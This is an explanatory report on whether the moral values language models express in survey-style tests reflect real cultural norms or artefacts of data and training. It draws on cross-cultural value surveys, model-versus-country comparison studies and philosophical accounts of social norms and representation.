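# Whether the moral values that language models express are cultural norms or artefacts of data and modelling

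## How do researchers read moral values off a language model?

People often ask large language models questions that call for a moral judgement, such as whether to report a colleague, what adult children owe their parents, or whether abortion can be justified. Since 2022 researchers have given these models questionnaires from psychology and political science, scored the replies, and compared the scores with surveys of people in different countries. They often report that a model's values are close to those of one country, frequently the United States. Researchers disagree about what such a result means. The model may have absorbed the norms of a human community, or the result may come from the wording of the questions, the choice of training texts or the training method.

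In this report, an expressed value is a moral judgement or priority that appears in a model's output, whether or not the model holds that value in any deeper sense. A value profile is a set of scores on moral or cultural dimensions, computed from many outputs. A cultural norm is a standard of conduct that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow.

### How a language model is made

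Developers train a language model on a corpus, a large body of text from web pages, books and other sources. They give the model a passage, have it assign a probability to every word that might come next, and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability the next time. After a huge number of repetitions, the model continues text well. The corpus includes people arguing, preaching and gossiping, so the most likely continuation of "Lying to your parents is" depends on the judgements that tend to follow similar words in the corpus.

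After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. In preference optimisation, human raters or another model compare alternative answers to the same question, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters may prefer a balanced or cautious answer to a blunt one, so this step, like pretraining, can affect the values the model expresses.

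A trained language model gives a probability for each possible next word, and software uses these probabilities to choose one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Because of this randomness, the same question can get a different answer each time, so researchers ask it many times and average the results.

### The questionnaires

The largest body of comparison data comes from political science. The World Values Survey (2025), a network of research teams that has polled adults since 1981, has covered more than 120 countries and began its eighth round in January 2024. Its interviewers ask about religion, family, politics and trust. Some of the questions are plainly moral, such as one that asks respondents to rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes, described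 in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, a paper on the same two dimensions, people at the traditional end also defer to authority and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

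Each country is one point on this map, and a researcher can compute a point for a language model from its answers to the same survey items. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) plotted six points for Google's model PaLM, one for each combination of two model sizes and three ways of estimating the model's answers.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organisations, started from the workplace. He compared employees of one company, IBM, across 40 countries and reduced the differences to a handful of dimensions. There are now six: power distance (how far less powerful people expect and accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (how sharply a society separates the roles of men and women), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. His questionnaire, the Values Survey Module or VSM, has 24 questions on these. In the opening block of Geert Hofstede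 BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents imagine an ideal job and rate features of it, such as time for personal or home life, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or none). Each dimension combines the average answers to four questions. The formula for power distance is

35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C,

where m07 is a population's mean answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that moves the whole score up or down.

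Moral psychologists built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to find out which kinds of moral concern matter to a person. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), published in 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the second version, the MFQ-2, using data from 25 populations. It has six scales: care, equality, proportionality (reward should match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate 36 statements from "Does not describe me at all" to "Describes me extremely well", as they did in *The immorality of too much money*, a study across 20 nations.

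Shalom Schwartz, also a psychologist, developed a theory of ten basic values that people treat as guiding aims in life, among them tradition, security, power, benevolence and self-direction. A refined version separates these into 19, as Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues explain in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 45 datasets. In the 21-item form of Schwartz's questionnaire, respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person described resembles them. Some people give high ratings to every item, so GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends subtracting each respondent's average across all items from every value score. The corrected scores show which values a person puts first.

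These instruments differ widely in how much of their content concerns morality. A finding that a model expresses American values may rest on answers to questions about bosses and free time, with none about right and wrong. Critics cited by Clausen and colleagues also object that two of the underlying theories, moral foundations theory and the theory behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, reflect a European and American perspective on morality.

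### Three ways of asking

In the simplest set-up, the researcher gives the model a survey question and its answer options without naming a country, culture or character. The resulting scores are the model's default profile. The researcher can also assign a persona first, such as a person from Iran, or ask the model what most Iranians would say. Scores from either method make up a steered profile, but the model is playing a role in the first case and answering a factual question in the second. It can answer the factual question correctly whatever its default answers are.

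Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the VSM to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. They compared each model's default profile with its profiles when an instruction named China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Hofstede recommends 50 respondents per population, so they asked every question 50 times, at the highest temperature, to approximate the variety of a human sample. The resemblance is loose because the variation in one model's answers comes from a random-number generator rather than from different life experiences.

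By default, five of the eight models scored closest to the United States. When the instructions named a country, seven of the eight moved closer overall to the countries named. France was the exception, as every model's scores under the French instruction were closer to the published American scores than to the French ones.

### From answers to "closer to country A"

"Closest" here is determined by simple arithmetic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher asks a model three survey questions many times and averages the answers to each. Because the scales have different lengths, the researcher converts each average to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest option and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest options. An average of 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 6.3 ÷ 9, or 0.70. The researcher converts the survey means of two countries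 in the same way.

| Survey item | Model's average | Model, 0–1 | Country A | Country B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion (1 never justifiable, 10 always) | 7.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Religion in one's life (1 very important, 4 not at all) | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Children must always obey (1 agree strongly, 5 disagree strongly) | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
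| Total distance | | | | | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The total for A is smaller, so the researcher writes that the model is closer to country A. Luther and Brown calculated distance this way, but with six dimension scores instead of three items. DeepSeek V3.1's gaps to the United States added up to 52.13 points and GPT-5's to 87.13.

A calculation like this always produces a nearest country, but only from the countries being compared, and Luther and Brown included six. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 came out nearest to Iran, although both companies are American. Few readers would conclude that these models have Iranian values, but the same calculation placed the other models nearest to the United States.

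Several conditions must hold before "closer to country A" supports any claim about A's values, and one is that the model's answers are stable. If a slightly different wording of the abortion question lowered the model's average from 7.3 to 4.6, its rescaled score would drop to 0.40, the totals would become 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, and the model would now be closer to B. Wording can matter this much in practice. Johnson's thesis records that LaMDA, another Google model, gave divergent answers in 2022 to nearly equivalent questions about family.

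The scale also has to mean the same thing on both sides of the comparison, which is hard to ensure even with people. Atari and colleagues revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire partly because researchers had found that scores on the older version could not be compared meaningfully across 27 countries, as people in different places responded to the items in different patterns. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, insisted on matched samples, which are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He criticised two researchers who compared Arab students at a university in the United Arab Emirates with IBM's Arab employees of around 1970 and expressed surprise that the scores differed. He wrote that they were comparing apples with oranges and should have been surprised only by similar scores.

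A language model has no age, job or employer, so researchers cannot match it to human samples on these traits. The guidance in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* rules out using the questionnaire on individuals or on a single group with nothing to compare it to. The constant C is a further problem, because adding ten points to it moves the model ten points along the dimension, nearer to some countries and farther from others, without any change in the model's answers. Hofstede did observe that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, even when they do not reproduce the published scores. By that standard, the gap between a model's Japanese and French personas is safer evidence than the gap between its default profile and Japan's published score, because subtracting one persona's score from the other cancels the constant.

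Being close to a group's answers also doesn't show where a model's answers came from. A program that ignores the question and always picks the exact middle of the scale would be at a distance of 0.15 from A and 0.30 from B. That is three times as close to A as the model in the table, even though nobody in A influenced the program's answers. To show that the people of A influenced the model's answers, a researcher needs evidence of a causal link.

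Different distributions of answers can also produce the same mean. Country A's 0.50 on religion could mean that people divide evenly between the two middle options, or that half answer "very important" and half "not at all", in which case no one holds the average view. For related reasons, Atari and colleagues warn against treating "country" and "culture" as the same thing.

### Two studies from 2022

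Two preprints from March 2022 framed the question. Both are now out of date, because the models they examined came before ChatGPT and had little or none of the post-training that shapes current assistants.

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the team ran in 2021 on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper appeared in revised form in the journal *AI and Ethics* in March 2026. Team members with ties to ten countries picked laws, speeches and philosophical texts with a clear moral stance. They had GPT-3 summarise each text several times and judged together whether the summaries kept its stance. They did not give the model a questionnaire.

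The model's summaries often did not preserve the values of the original texts. Australia's 1996 firearms law makes gun ownership a privilege subject to public safety. Four of six summaries kept that sense reasonably well, but one contained a prediction of "the end of the right to self-defense" and a call for Australians to have the bill voted down. Three of nine summaries preserved Simone de Beauvoir's ironic account of the man who wants a woman to resist before she yields; another gave dating advice about women's taste for dangerous men. Of twelve summaries of a French government text on *laïcité*, the state's principle of secularism, one kept the original framing, while several turned it into hostility towards Islam. Summaries of international texts preserved the original values more often, as did seven of eight summaries of a United Nations convention on women's rights.

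Johnson and colleagues attribute the pattern to a corpus that was 93 per cent English and drew heavily on American sources. In support, they cite the World Values Survey, in which 28.3 per cent of American respondents had carried a weapon for security, against 4.7 per cent of Australians. The gun summary is their best evidence because it contains recognisable phrases from American campaigns, which a number on a scale cannot. But it is only one output in six, and Americans disagree about the value it expresses. In a 2019 poll they cite, 81 per cent of Republicans and 21 per cent of Democrats put the right to own guns above controlling ownership.

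Some of the other failures look like poor summarising. One de Beauvoir summary repeated the same sentences until it hit the length limit, and GPT-3 also mangled a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. The researchers present their examples as illustrations and do not claim that they are statistically representative or that GPT-3 held fixed values.

The other preprint brought in the surveys. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, were by their own account the first to measure cultural values in large language models. Their three models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, filled in blanks and could not hold a conversation. So the researchers rewrote the VSM and more than 200 World Values Survey questions as sentences with a gap, for example "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and translated them into 13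 languages, each of which stood for one country. The score for a sentence was

log P(important) − log P(unimportant),

which is above zero when the model gives "important" the higher probability. They rescaled the human answers from the World Values Survey to run from 0 to 1, averaged them by topic, and checked whether the countries that ranked high in the surveys also ranked high in the models' scores.

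The models' scores varied between languages, but they did not correlate significantly with human scores on any of the six VSM dimensions or eleven World Values Survey topics. With only thirteen countries in the sample, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The disagreement between models is harder to attribute to the surveys. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet their scores for individualism and masculinity were, if anything, negatively correlated (−0.14 and −0.41). Arora and colleagues concluded that fairly minor training choices can greatly affect the values a model picks up. They also suspected that the data played a part, because a small, unrepresentative group of editors writes each Wikipedia and people may express themselves differently online than in a survey.

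### Two readings of a value profile

On the cultural interpretation, a model's profile resembles that of country A because people in A wrote, selected or rated much of the text it learned from. Their shared standards shaped that text, and the model learned the pattern and reproduces it when answering the questionnaire. A default profile close to that of the United States would then be indirect evidence that the model has learned American norms.

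On the artefact reading, the resemblance is a by-product. The scores come from the answer format, the texts that happened to enter the corpus or the developer's training choices, and the people of A need not live by any corresponding norm. Defenders of the cultural reading can cite the Australian gun law that a model restated in the language of American campaigners. But mBERT and XLM were trained on the same encyclopaedia and ranked the same 13 countries differently, which is evidence for the artefact reading.

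## What makes a value or norm belong to a community?

On the cultural reading, a model whose expressed values resemble country A's has learned the standards of the people there. Defending that claim requires explaining what makes a standard theirs. Studies of models often conflate four things: what individuals privately think, the average of their survey answers, the norms they hold one another to, and what is actually right or wrong.

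One example shows the difference between individual attitudes, their average, a community's norm and what is actually right or wrong. *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) recounts interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Each landlord's willingness is an attitude, one person's judgement for or against something. The average, 100 per cent, summarises those attitudes. Whether the landlords had a norm against unmarried tenants depends on what they expected of one another, which the average doesn't measure. Counting landlords also cannot settle whether it is wrong to turn such a couple away.

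A group can have a norm that is morally indefensible. Galoob and Hill (2015), in *Norms, Attitudes and Compliance*, give the example that young girls should not be educated, which is a norm in any group that accepts it. So whether a model's answer matches a community's norm does not establish whether the answer is morally right.

### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

Bicchieri defines a social norm for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

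1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to this type of situation.
2. They prefer to follow the rule, provided that they believe (a) enough others follow it and (b) enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that those others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

The first condition links a norm to the situations it applies to. For example, people who know the rule about returning gifts also know that it doesn't apply when the gift was a bribe. Belief (a) usually comes from watching what others do. Belief (b) is about obligation, so it goes beyond a prudential judgement, such as that everyone ought to drive on the same side of the road.

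A norm differs from a habit in that people prefer to follow it only if others do. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, but would not ask for a salary that matched her education if her colleagues went by seniority. The same dependence appears in a game played for money, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a cooperative norm likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and likes cooperating alone least. That player cooperates when they expect the other to cooperate and defects when they expect the other to defect.

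A norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer would have counted very few acts of reciprocity, yet nobody broke the norm of reciprocity, and it explains much of what they did.

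The definition leaves out much of morality. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates social norms, which people follow conditionally, from moral norms, which they consider binding whatever others do. It is reasonable to excuse someone for not paying dues because nobody else pays, but few people would excuse a soldier for killing prisoners because his comrades did. Many items on moral questionnaires concern harm and cruelty, where people feel bound unconditionally, so an account of what a community holds its members to has to cover both kinds of norm.

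### Norms as attitudes and as commitments

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), the book that Galoob and Hill review, the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood discuss both moral and social norms. They hold that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that this is so. These attitudes are judging an act forbidden or required, expecting others to comply, and resenting those who don't. On their account, people justify a social norm partly by pointing to what the group does, but justify a moral norm without doing so.

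On this account, the main function of norms is to let people hold one another accountable. A rule against urinating in public swimming pools can be a norm even if most swimmers break it, because they still disapprove of others who do. Brennan and colleagues also use an imaginary people, the Philanthropians, to argue against Bicchieri. Nearly all Philanthropians would rather spend their income on luxuries than give it away, but they condemn anyone who doesn't give. They have a norm of giving that couldn't be inferred from their desires.

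A second imaginary people, the Chastians, live chastely but would prefer to follow a norm of unchaste behaviour if everyone else followed it and expected it. Brennan and colleagues say that Bicchieri's definition wrongly implies that the Chastians have such a norm. Bicchieri could reply that they know of no such rule and so fail her first condition. The Philanthropians are a harder case for her, and they are also relevant to the questionnaires. Hofstede's items about an ideal job record what people want, while the World Values Survey's question on whether abortion is justifiable records a judgement about right and wrong, which is much closer to what makes up a norm.

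Margaret Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts from what people commit to together. Two people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to do so and both know that both have done this. If Bob asks Lily whether they should dance and Lily agrees, neither can then call it off alone. Each also has the standing to demand that the other keep to the commitment and to rebuke a lapse. People can also be jointly committed to a belief. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not react with amazement when he announces an important theorem, even if she has private doubts.

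Gilbert holds that a group shares a value when its members are jointly committed to believing, as a body, that something has that value. It is not enough for every member to happen to admire courage, for example. De Vecchi (2015) objects in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue* that Gilbert treats values like any other belief a group might adopt. De Vecchi follows the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that people grasp values by feeling them. She also argues that some values, such as solidarity, are collective by nature and help to hold a group together. If De Vecchi is right, agreement with written statements captures only part of what a community values.

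Scale is a bigger difficulty in applying Gilbert's account here. Her clearest cases involve two people talking to each other. It is hard to see how millions of strangers could all express their readiness to one another and all know that everyone had done so. The account therefore suits a small community, such as a congregation or a village, better than a country such as Japan.

### When people misjudge one another

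The three accounts lead to different conclusions when people are wrong about each other's opinions. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold the opposite. *The Rules We Live By* describes how this could happen with the veil. Many women may dislike wearing it, but each may take the other women's veils as a sign of deep religious conviction, so they all wear it.

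Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for such a pattern among married men aged 18 to 35 in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 men in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30 from the same area, so the average man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men to guess accurately how the rest of their session had answered, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, 82 per cent agreed and 92 per cent underestimated the figure. Only 4 per cent of young married men had a wife who worked outside the home.

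The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of the online sample a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included support for women working and others did not. The difference between the average counts gives the share of men who support women working, without revealing any man's opinion, and it was 80 per cent.

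Part of the study comes close to testing Bicchieri's second condition. The researchers told a random half of the Riyadh men how many in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. The app was chosen by 23 per cent of the uninformed men and by 9 points more of the informed men, and the increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the wives of informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6 per cent) and to have had an interview (up 5 points from 1 per cent). The sample was too small to detect a change in employment.

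If the men had been reluctant only out of conviction, learning their neighbours' opinions should have made no difference. But about two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card, so expectations about others explain only part of their behaviour. A man who guesses that support is 60 per cent when it is 87 per cent has also underestimated it, but he still thinks most of his neighbours are in favour.

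On Bicchieri's definition, these men could have had a norm against women working, because the beliefs that sustain a norm may be false. *Explaining Norms* makes this harder to say, because only a small minority disapproved and nobody can know that disapproval is common when it isn't. For Gilbert, it would depend on whether the men had openly committed themselves. In a further survey, many men said that they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men also misjudged the others most. Bicchieri's definition handles the case best, because the husbands' beliefs about one another were part of what held them back.

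To use invented numbers, suppose a language model learned from what Saudi men say in public, where supporters of women's work mostly keep quiet, and agrees with the survey statement in 40 runs out of 100. That is 42 points below the real survey figure of 82 per cent, so a researcher would report a poor match with Saudi values. But if Saudi men, asked to guess, also put support at 40 per cent, the model has reproduced the perceived norm exactly. A model that agreed in 82 runs would match the men's private attitudes but would not match the perceived norm, which helped to keep their wives at home.

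The problem extends beyond Saudi Arabia. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) found misperceptions across nationally representative samples from 60 countries. In less gender-equal countries, people underestimated support for women's basic rights and for affirmative action, and they underestimated men's support most. In more gender-equal countries, people still underestimated support for basic rights but overestimated support for affirmative action, especially among women. A researcher therefore can't estimate perceived norms from attitudes by shifting every survey mean a few points in the conservative direction.

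Even within one country, the gap depends on the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The students showed largely the same underestimation when they answered the questions from the 2020 study, but their answers to three questions about how women's employment affects the family followed markedly different patterns.

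### What an average leaves out

A survey mean can misrepresent a community's values even when its members judge one another's views correctly. If half a community answers 1 on the World Values Survey's abortion item and half answers 10, a model that answers 5 or 6 is close to the mean but at least four points away from every member.

Such a community may have no norm on abortion, or it may contain two groups with a norm each. The definition in *Explaining Norms* doesn't settle which, because Brennan and colleagues leave open how many people make up a significant proportion. If half is enough, and each half knows what the other thinks, the community has two norms that contradict each other. Avoiding this requires either a threshold above half or dividing the population into groups before counting. Even unanimous approval would not be enough to establish a norm, since people might all approve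 of brushing their teeth in the morning without expecting anything of anyone else.

Averages also mislead when researchers use them to describe individuals. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a pattern among people from a pattern among group averages. In the following invented example, surveys in three countries ask whether adult children must take in their ageing parents.

| Country | Share living in villages | Villagers who agree | Townspeople who agree | Everyone who agrees |
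|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 24% | 44% | 40% |
| Y | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Z | 80% | 56% | 76% | 60% |

In all three countries, belief in this duty is 20 points lower among villagers than among townspeople. But agreement is higher in the countries with more villagers, so someone who saw only the first and last columns of figures would naturally conclude that villagers believe in it more.

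The rule against using Hofstede's questionnaire on individuals guards against a similar mistake. A high American score for individualism shows how average American answers compare with averages elsewhere, but a given American may not be an individualist, and Americans who score high on one of the four questions behind the dimension may not score high on the other three. Researchers who tell a model to answer as a Japanese person, and then mark it against Japan's national score, are treating a national average as a description of an individual.

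### Culture as something people do

All of this assumes that a community has values which a good enough instrument could record. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) dispute this in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 per cent used nationality as a stand-in for culture. In more than a quarter of the 57 papers, the researchers conceded that their stand-ins were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Zhou and colleagues think that finer categories would not be enough. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, a family of disciplines that study language together with social life, and argue that people create culture as they deal with one another, a process that a list of national traits leaves out.

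One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to use Spanish because Lupe's isn't good enough. They are fighting over who is authentically Mexican, and by doing so in these terms, both confirm that Spanish matters. The girls might agree on a survey item about the importance of Spanish, but their answers wouldn't show how they use the language to challenge each other's authenticity.

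Zhou and colleagues conclude that programs that collect "cultural facts" from online discussions mainly collect stereotypes. A Midwestern American who says "pop" for a fizzy drink shows where they come from, whereas a post remarking that Midwesterners say "pop" is evidence of what its writer believes about Midwesterners. Such beliefs can outlast the facts behind them. People still describe Pittsburghers in terms that once indicated an industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or higher education. This argument is much weaker against surveys, in which respondents at least speak for themselves.

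Others take the objection further. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid but have different meanings. They conclude that a model can fit a culture only in a particular conversation, with a user who finds the answer meaningful. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) criticises Hofstede's definition of culture as "collective programming of the mind" and argues that researchers should begin by asking "when is culture?" But Mwesigwa agrees with the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu that all cultures have some things in common, since otherwise people from different cultures could not communicate.

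Defenders of surveys can reply that the answers track something lasting. In the 60-country data, Bursztyn and colleagues found that both people's own support for women's rights and the support they perceived in others correlated with female employment and with efforts to get women into leadership. Attitudes can also hold fairly steady. In the 2010–2011 Arab Barometer survey, 79 per cent of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 approved of women working outside the home, close to the 82 per cent that Bursztyn and colleagues found years later. This similarity would be a strange coincidence if people made their culture afresh in every encounter.

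The reply answers the strongest version of the objection, but it does not show that surveys of attitudes measure norms. An association does not show what causes what. Bicchieri also reports that people's own moral beliefs, even about honesty, tend not to correlate with their behaviour, while their beliefs about what their group approves of predict it more reliably. In Saudi Arabia, approval of wives working outside the home was 82 per cent, but only 4 per cent of wives did so. The questionnaires that researchers give to language models ask mainly about respondents' own views, which are the weaker predictor of behaviour.

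### The conditions for a community's norm

A norm can belong to a community only if the community's members deal with one another or at least recognise one another as members. Sharing a nationality does not guarantee this. Enough members must know the norm and the situations it covers. Enough must also be ready to follow it and believe that others follow it and expect them to do the same, although readiness to follow a moral norm may not depend on those beliefs. If a member breaks the norm, the others must consider it appropriate to rebuke that member or make a demand of them. The norm need not be morally correct, and members can break it often or privately dislike it.

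A shared value requires less enforcement than a norm, but most members must actually hold the attitude, and most must know that the others hold it too. The Saudi men's approval of women's work met the first requirement, but too many of them misjudged the others' views for it to clearly meet the second. A survey mean is evidence about the first requirement only, and weak evidence if opinion is split. To show that a community has a norm, a researcher also needs to know what people think others expect of them, and what happens to someone who ignores the norm.

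## In what sense could a model represent a community's values?

Even if a language model's answers agree with a norm that a community is known to have, whether the model represents the community's values depends on what "represent" means. People use the word for at least four relations.

A thought experiment helps to distinguish them. A developer trains a model only on letters that the people of a remote village have written to one another over two hundred years, and we assume there are enough letters for the model to write fluently. The villagers often make moral judgements in their letters. They condemn children who neglect their ageing parents, but see nothing wrong with paying a neighbour to bring in the hay. Nobody in the village has ever paid a stranger to nurse a dying parent, or discussed the idea. A visitor asks the model whether doing so would be wrong, and it answers yes.

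### Four senses of "represent"

A thermometer represents a room's temperature by carrying information about it. Its reading rises and falls with the temperature, so anyone who can read the scale can tell how warm the room is. Similarly, a model carries information about the villagers' judgements if different judgements would have led to different answers. The answers don't have to agree with the judgements. A thermometer with an upside-down scale is as informative as any other to a user who knows about the mistake, and the same is true of a model that reliably gives the opposite of the village's view.

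A sample represents a population by resembling it, which can mean several things. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) found that people call a sample representative when it is typical, when its proportions match the population's, or when it covers everyone. Suppose 70 of 100 villagers think it wrong to sell land to outsiders. A model that condemned such sales every time would be typical of the village. One that condemned them in 70 runs out of 100 would match its proportions, and one that gave each view occasionally would cover both views. Resemblance requires no causal link between the model and the community, so even a program that always picks the middle of the scale can resemble a country.

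A member of parliament represents voters by speaking for them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes this from the way a picture represents its subject, and notes that German has a separate verb for each, *vertreten* and *darstellen*. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin analysed the political sense in 1967. The formal side of this sense has two parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, that gives representatives their position. Accountability is constituents' power to punish their representatives, or at least to get a response from them. Pitkin treated resemblance as a separate matter, with its own standard of success.

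The villagers did not appoint the model and cannot vote it out. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes a gentler kind of accountability, in which representatives explain their reasons and both sides question each other to check whether they still agree. A model can produce reasons on request, but the villagers' replies will not change its answers to the next visitor unless the developer retrains it.

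Some theories of representation have weaker requirements. Lobbyists and charities speak for people who never elected them, and on Andrew Rehfeld's theory a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. If that theory extends to machines, a ministry could make the model the village's representative just by consulting it instead of the villagers. The model would have that status because the ministry accepted it, even if its answers were wildly wrong about the village. *Self-Authorized Representatives* considers how to assess people who claim to speak for others without an election or the threat of removal. A company that advertised its model as the voice of a culture would be making the same kind of claim.

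People also say that someone's grandmother represents the old values of a place, meaning that she holds them. This kind of representation, by membership, requires her to be ready to follow the community's norms and to belong among people who may rebuke one another for breaking them. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue that chatbots do not meet these requirements. For Habermas, a speaker who calls an act wrong makes a claim that other people can challenge, and the claim depends on the speaker's relationships with them in a shared social world. Monti concludes that chatbots have no such relationships, and that their claims are at best derived from those of the people who wrote the training texts.

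When researchers write that a model "holds the values of country A", they describe it as if it were a member of that country, but a small distance between the model's scores and the country's is evidence only that the two are similar. The cultural reading makes the further claim that they are similar because the model's scores carry information about the people of A.

### From judgements to texts to answers

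The best argument for that claim goes as follows:

1. The moral judgements of a community's members shape the texts they write.
2. Those texts shape the model.
3. The judgements survive both steps, so that if the members had judged differently, the model's answers would differ to match.
4. Therefore the model's answers carry the community's judgements.

The argument fails without the claim that the judgements survive. A community's judgements could shape a model without being recoverable from it, just as the weather shapes a harvest but nobody can work out from the weight of the grain which days were wet.

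A community's judgements shape its texts, but so do other things. People write about what is disputed or surprising and seldom about what everyone takes for granted. If all the villagers agree that a hungry child must be fed, whoever the parents are, there may be no letter about it. Some villagers write every day and others can't write. Letter-writers also suit their opinions to their readers, much as many Saudi husbands who approved of women working rarely told their friends. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) think that models learn a great deal about morality, but in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* they concede that cultures with strong oral traditions are lost among the many other voices in the data.

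In the village, the texts certainly shape the model, because the developer used nothing else. Commercial models have other influences too. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, note that tens of thousands of employees rate the outputs of such models, and that users affect the answers through their prompts. Still, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on the same work, someone with the right access to a model and its corpus can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors.

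Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a useful test for the claim that the judgements survive, although they devised it for a different property, intelligibility. They ask whether a model trained on data with some property would reliably produce outputs with that property, and whether a model trained on data without it would reliably produce outputs without it. Today's models produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. They call the test rough, and neither necessary nor sufficient.

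To apply it to values, suppose the developer trains a second model on letters from another village, which are the same except that the writers think grown children owe their parents nothing. If one model's answers condemn neglectful children and the other's excuse them, the answers depend on the villagers' judgements. If both models' answers condemn them, the condemnation must come from something the two models share, such as the wording of the question. On a subject that fills thousands of letters, the answers would very probably differ, and the argument would succeed.

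The visitor's question about the hired nurse is harder. The two models might well disagree about that too, which would show that the answer depends on what each village thinks about neglect, but not that either village has a view about nurses. Lederman and Mahowald mention that a very precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought about. The reading is still right or wrong, because the room has a temperature. It isn't obvious that the village has an opinion in the same way. If nearly all the villagers would say the same thing if asked, the model's answer can be right or wrong about how they would respond. But half of them might think of neglected parents and the other half of hired haymakers. Or they might have no view until they had argued about it for a month, and the outcome might depend on who spoke first.

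Even if the villagers would all agree, the model would have predicted an attitude and not a norm, because a rule is a norm among people only if they know it. A researcher who has only the letters can't tell which of these situations is real. The model's tone may not help either. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, including questions raised by small groups and anything truly new, and that the model may give no sign that it is in such a situation.

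### Does a shared word bring shared norms with it?

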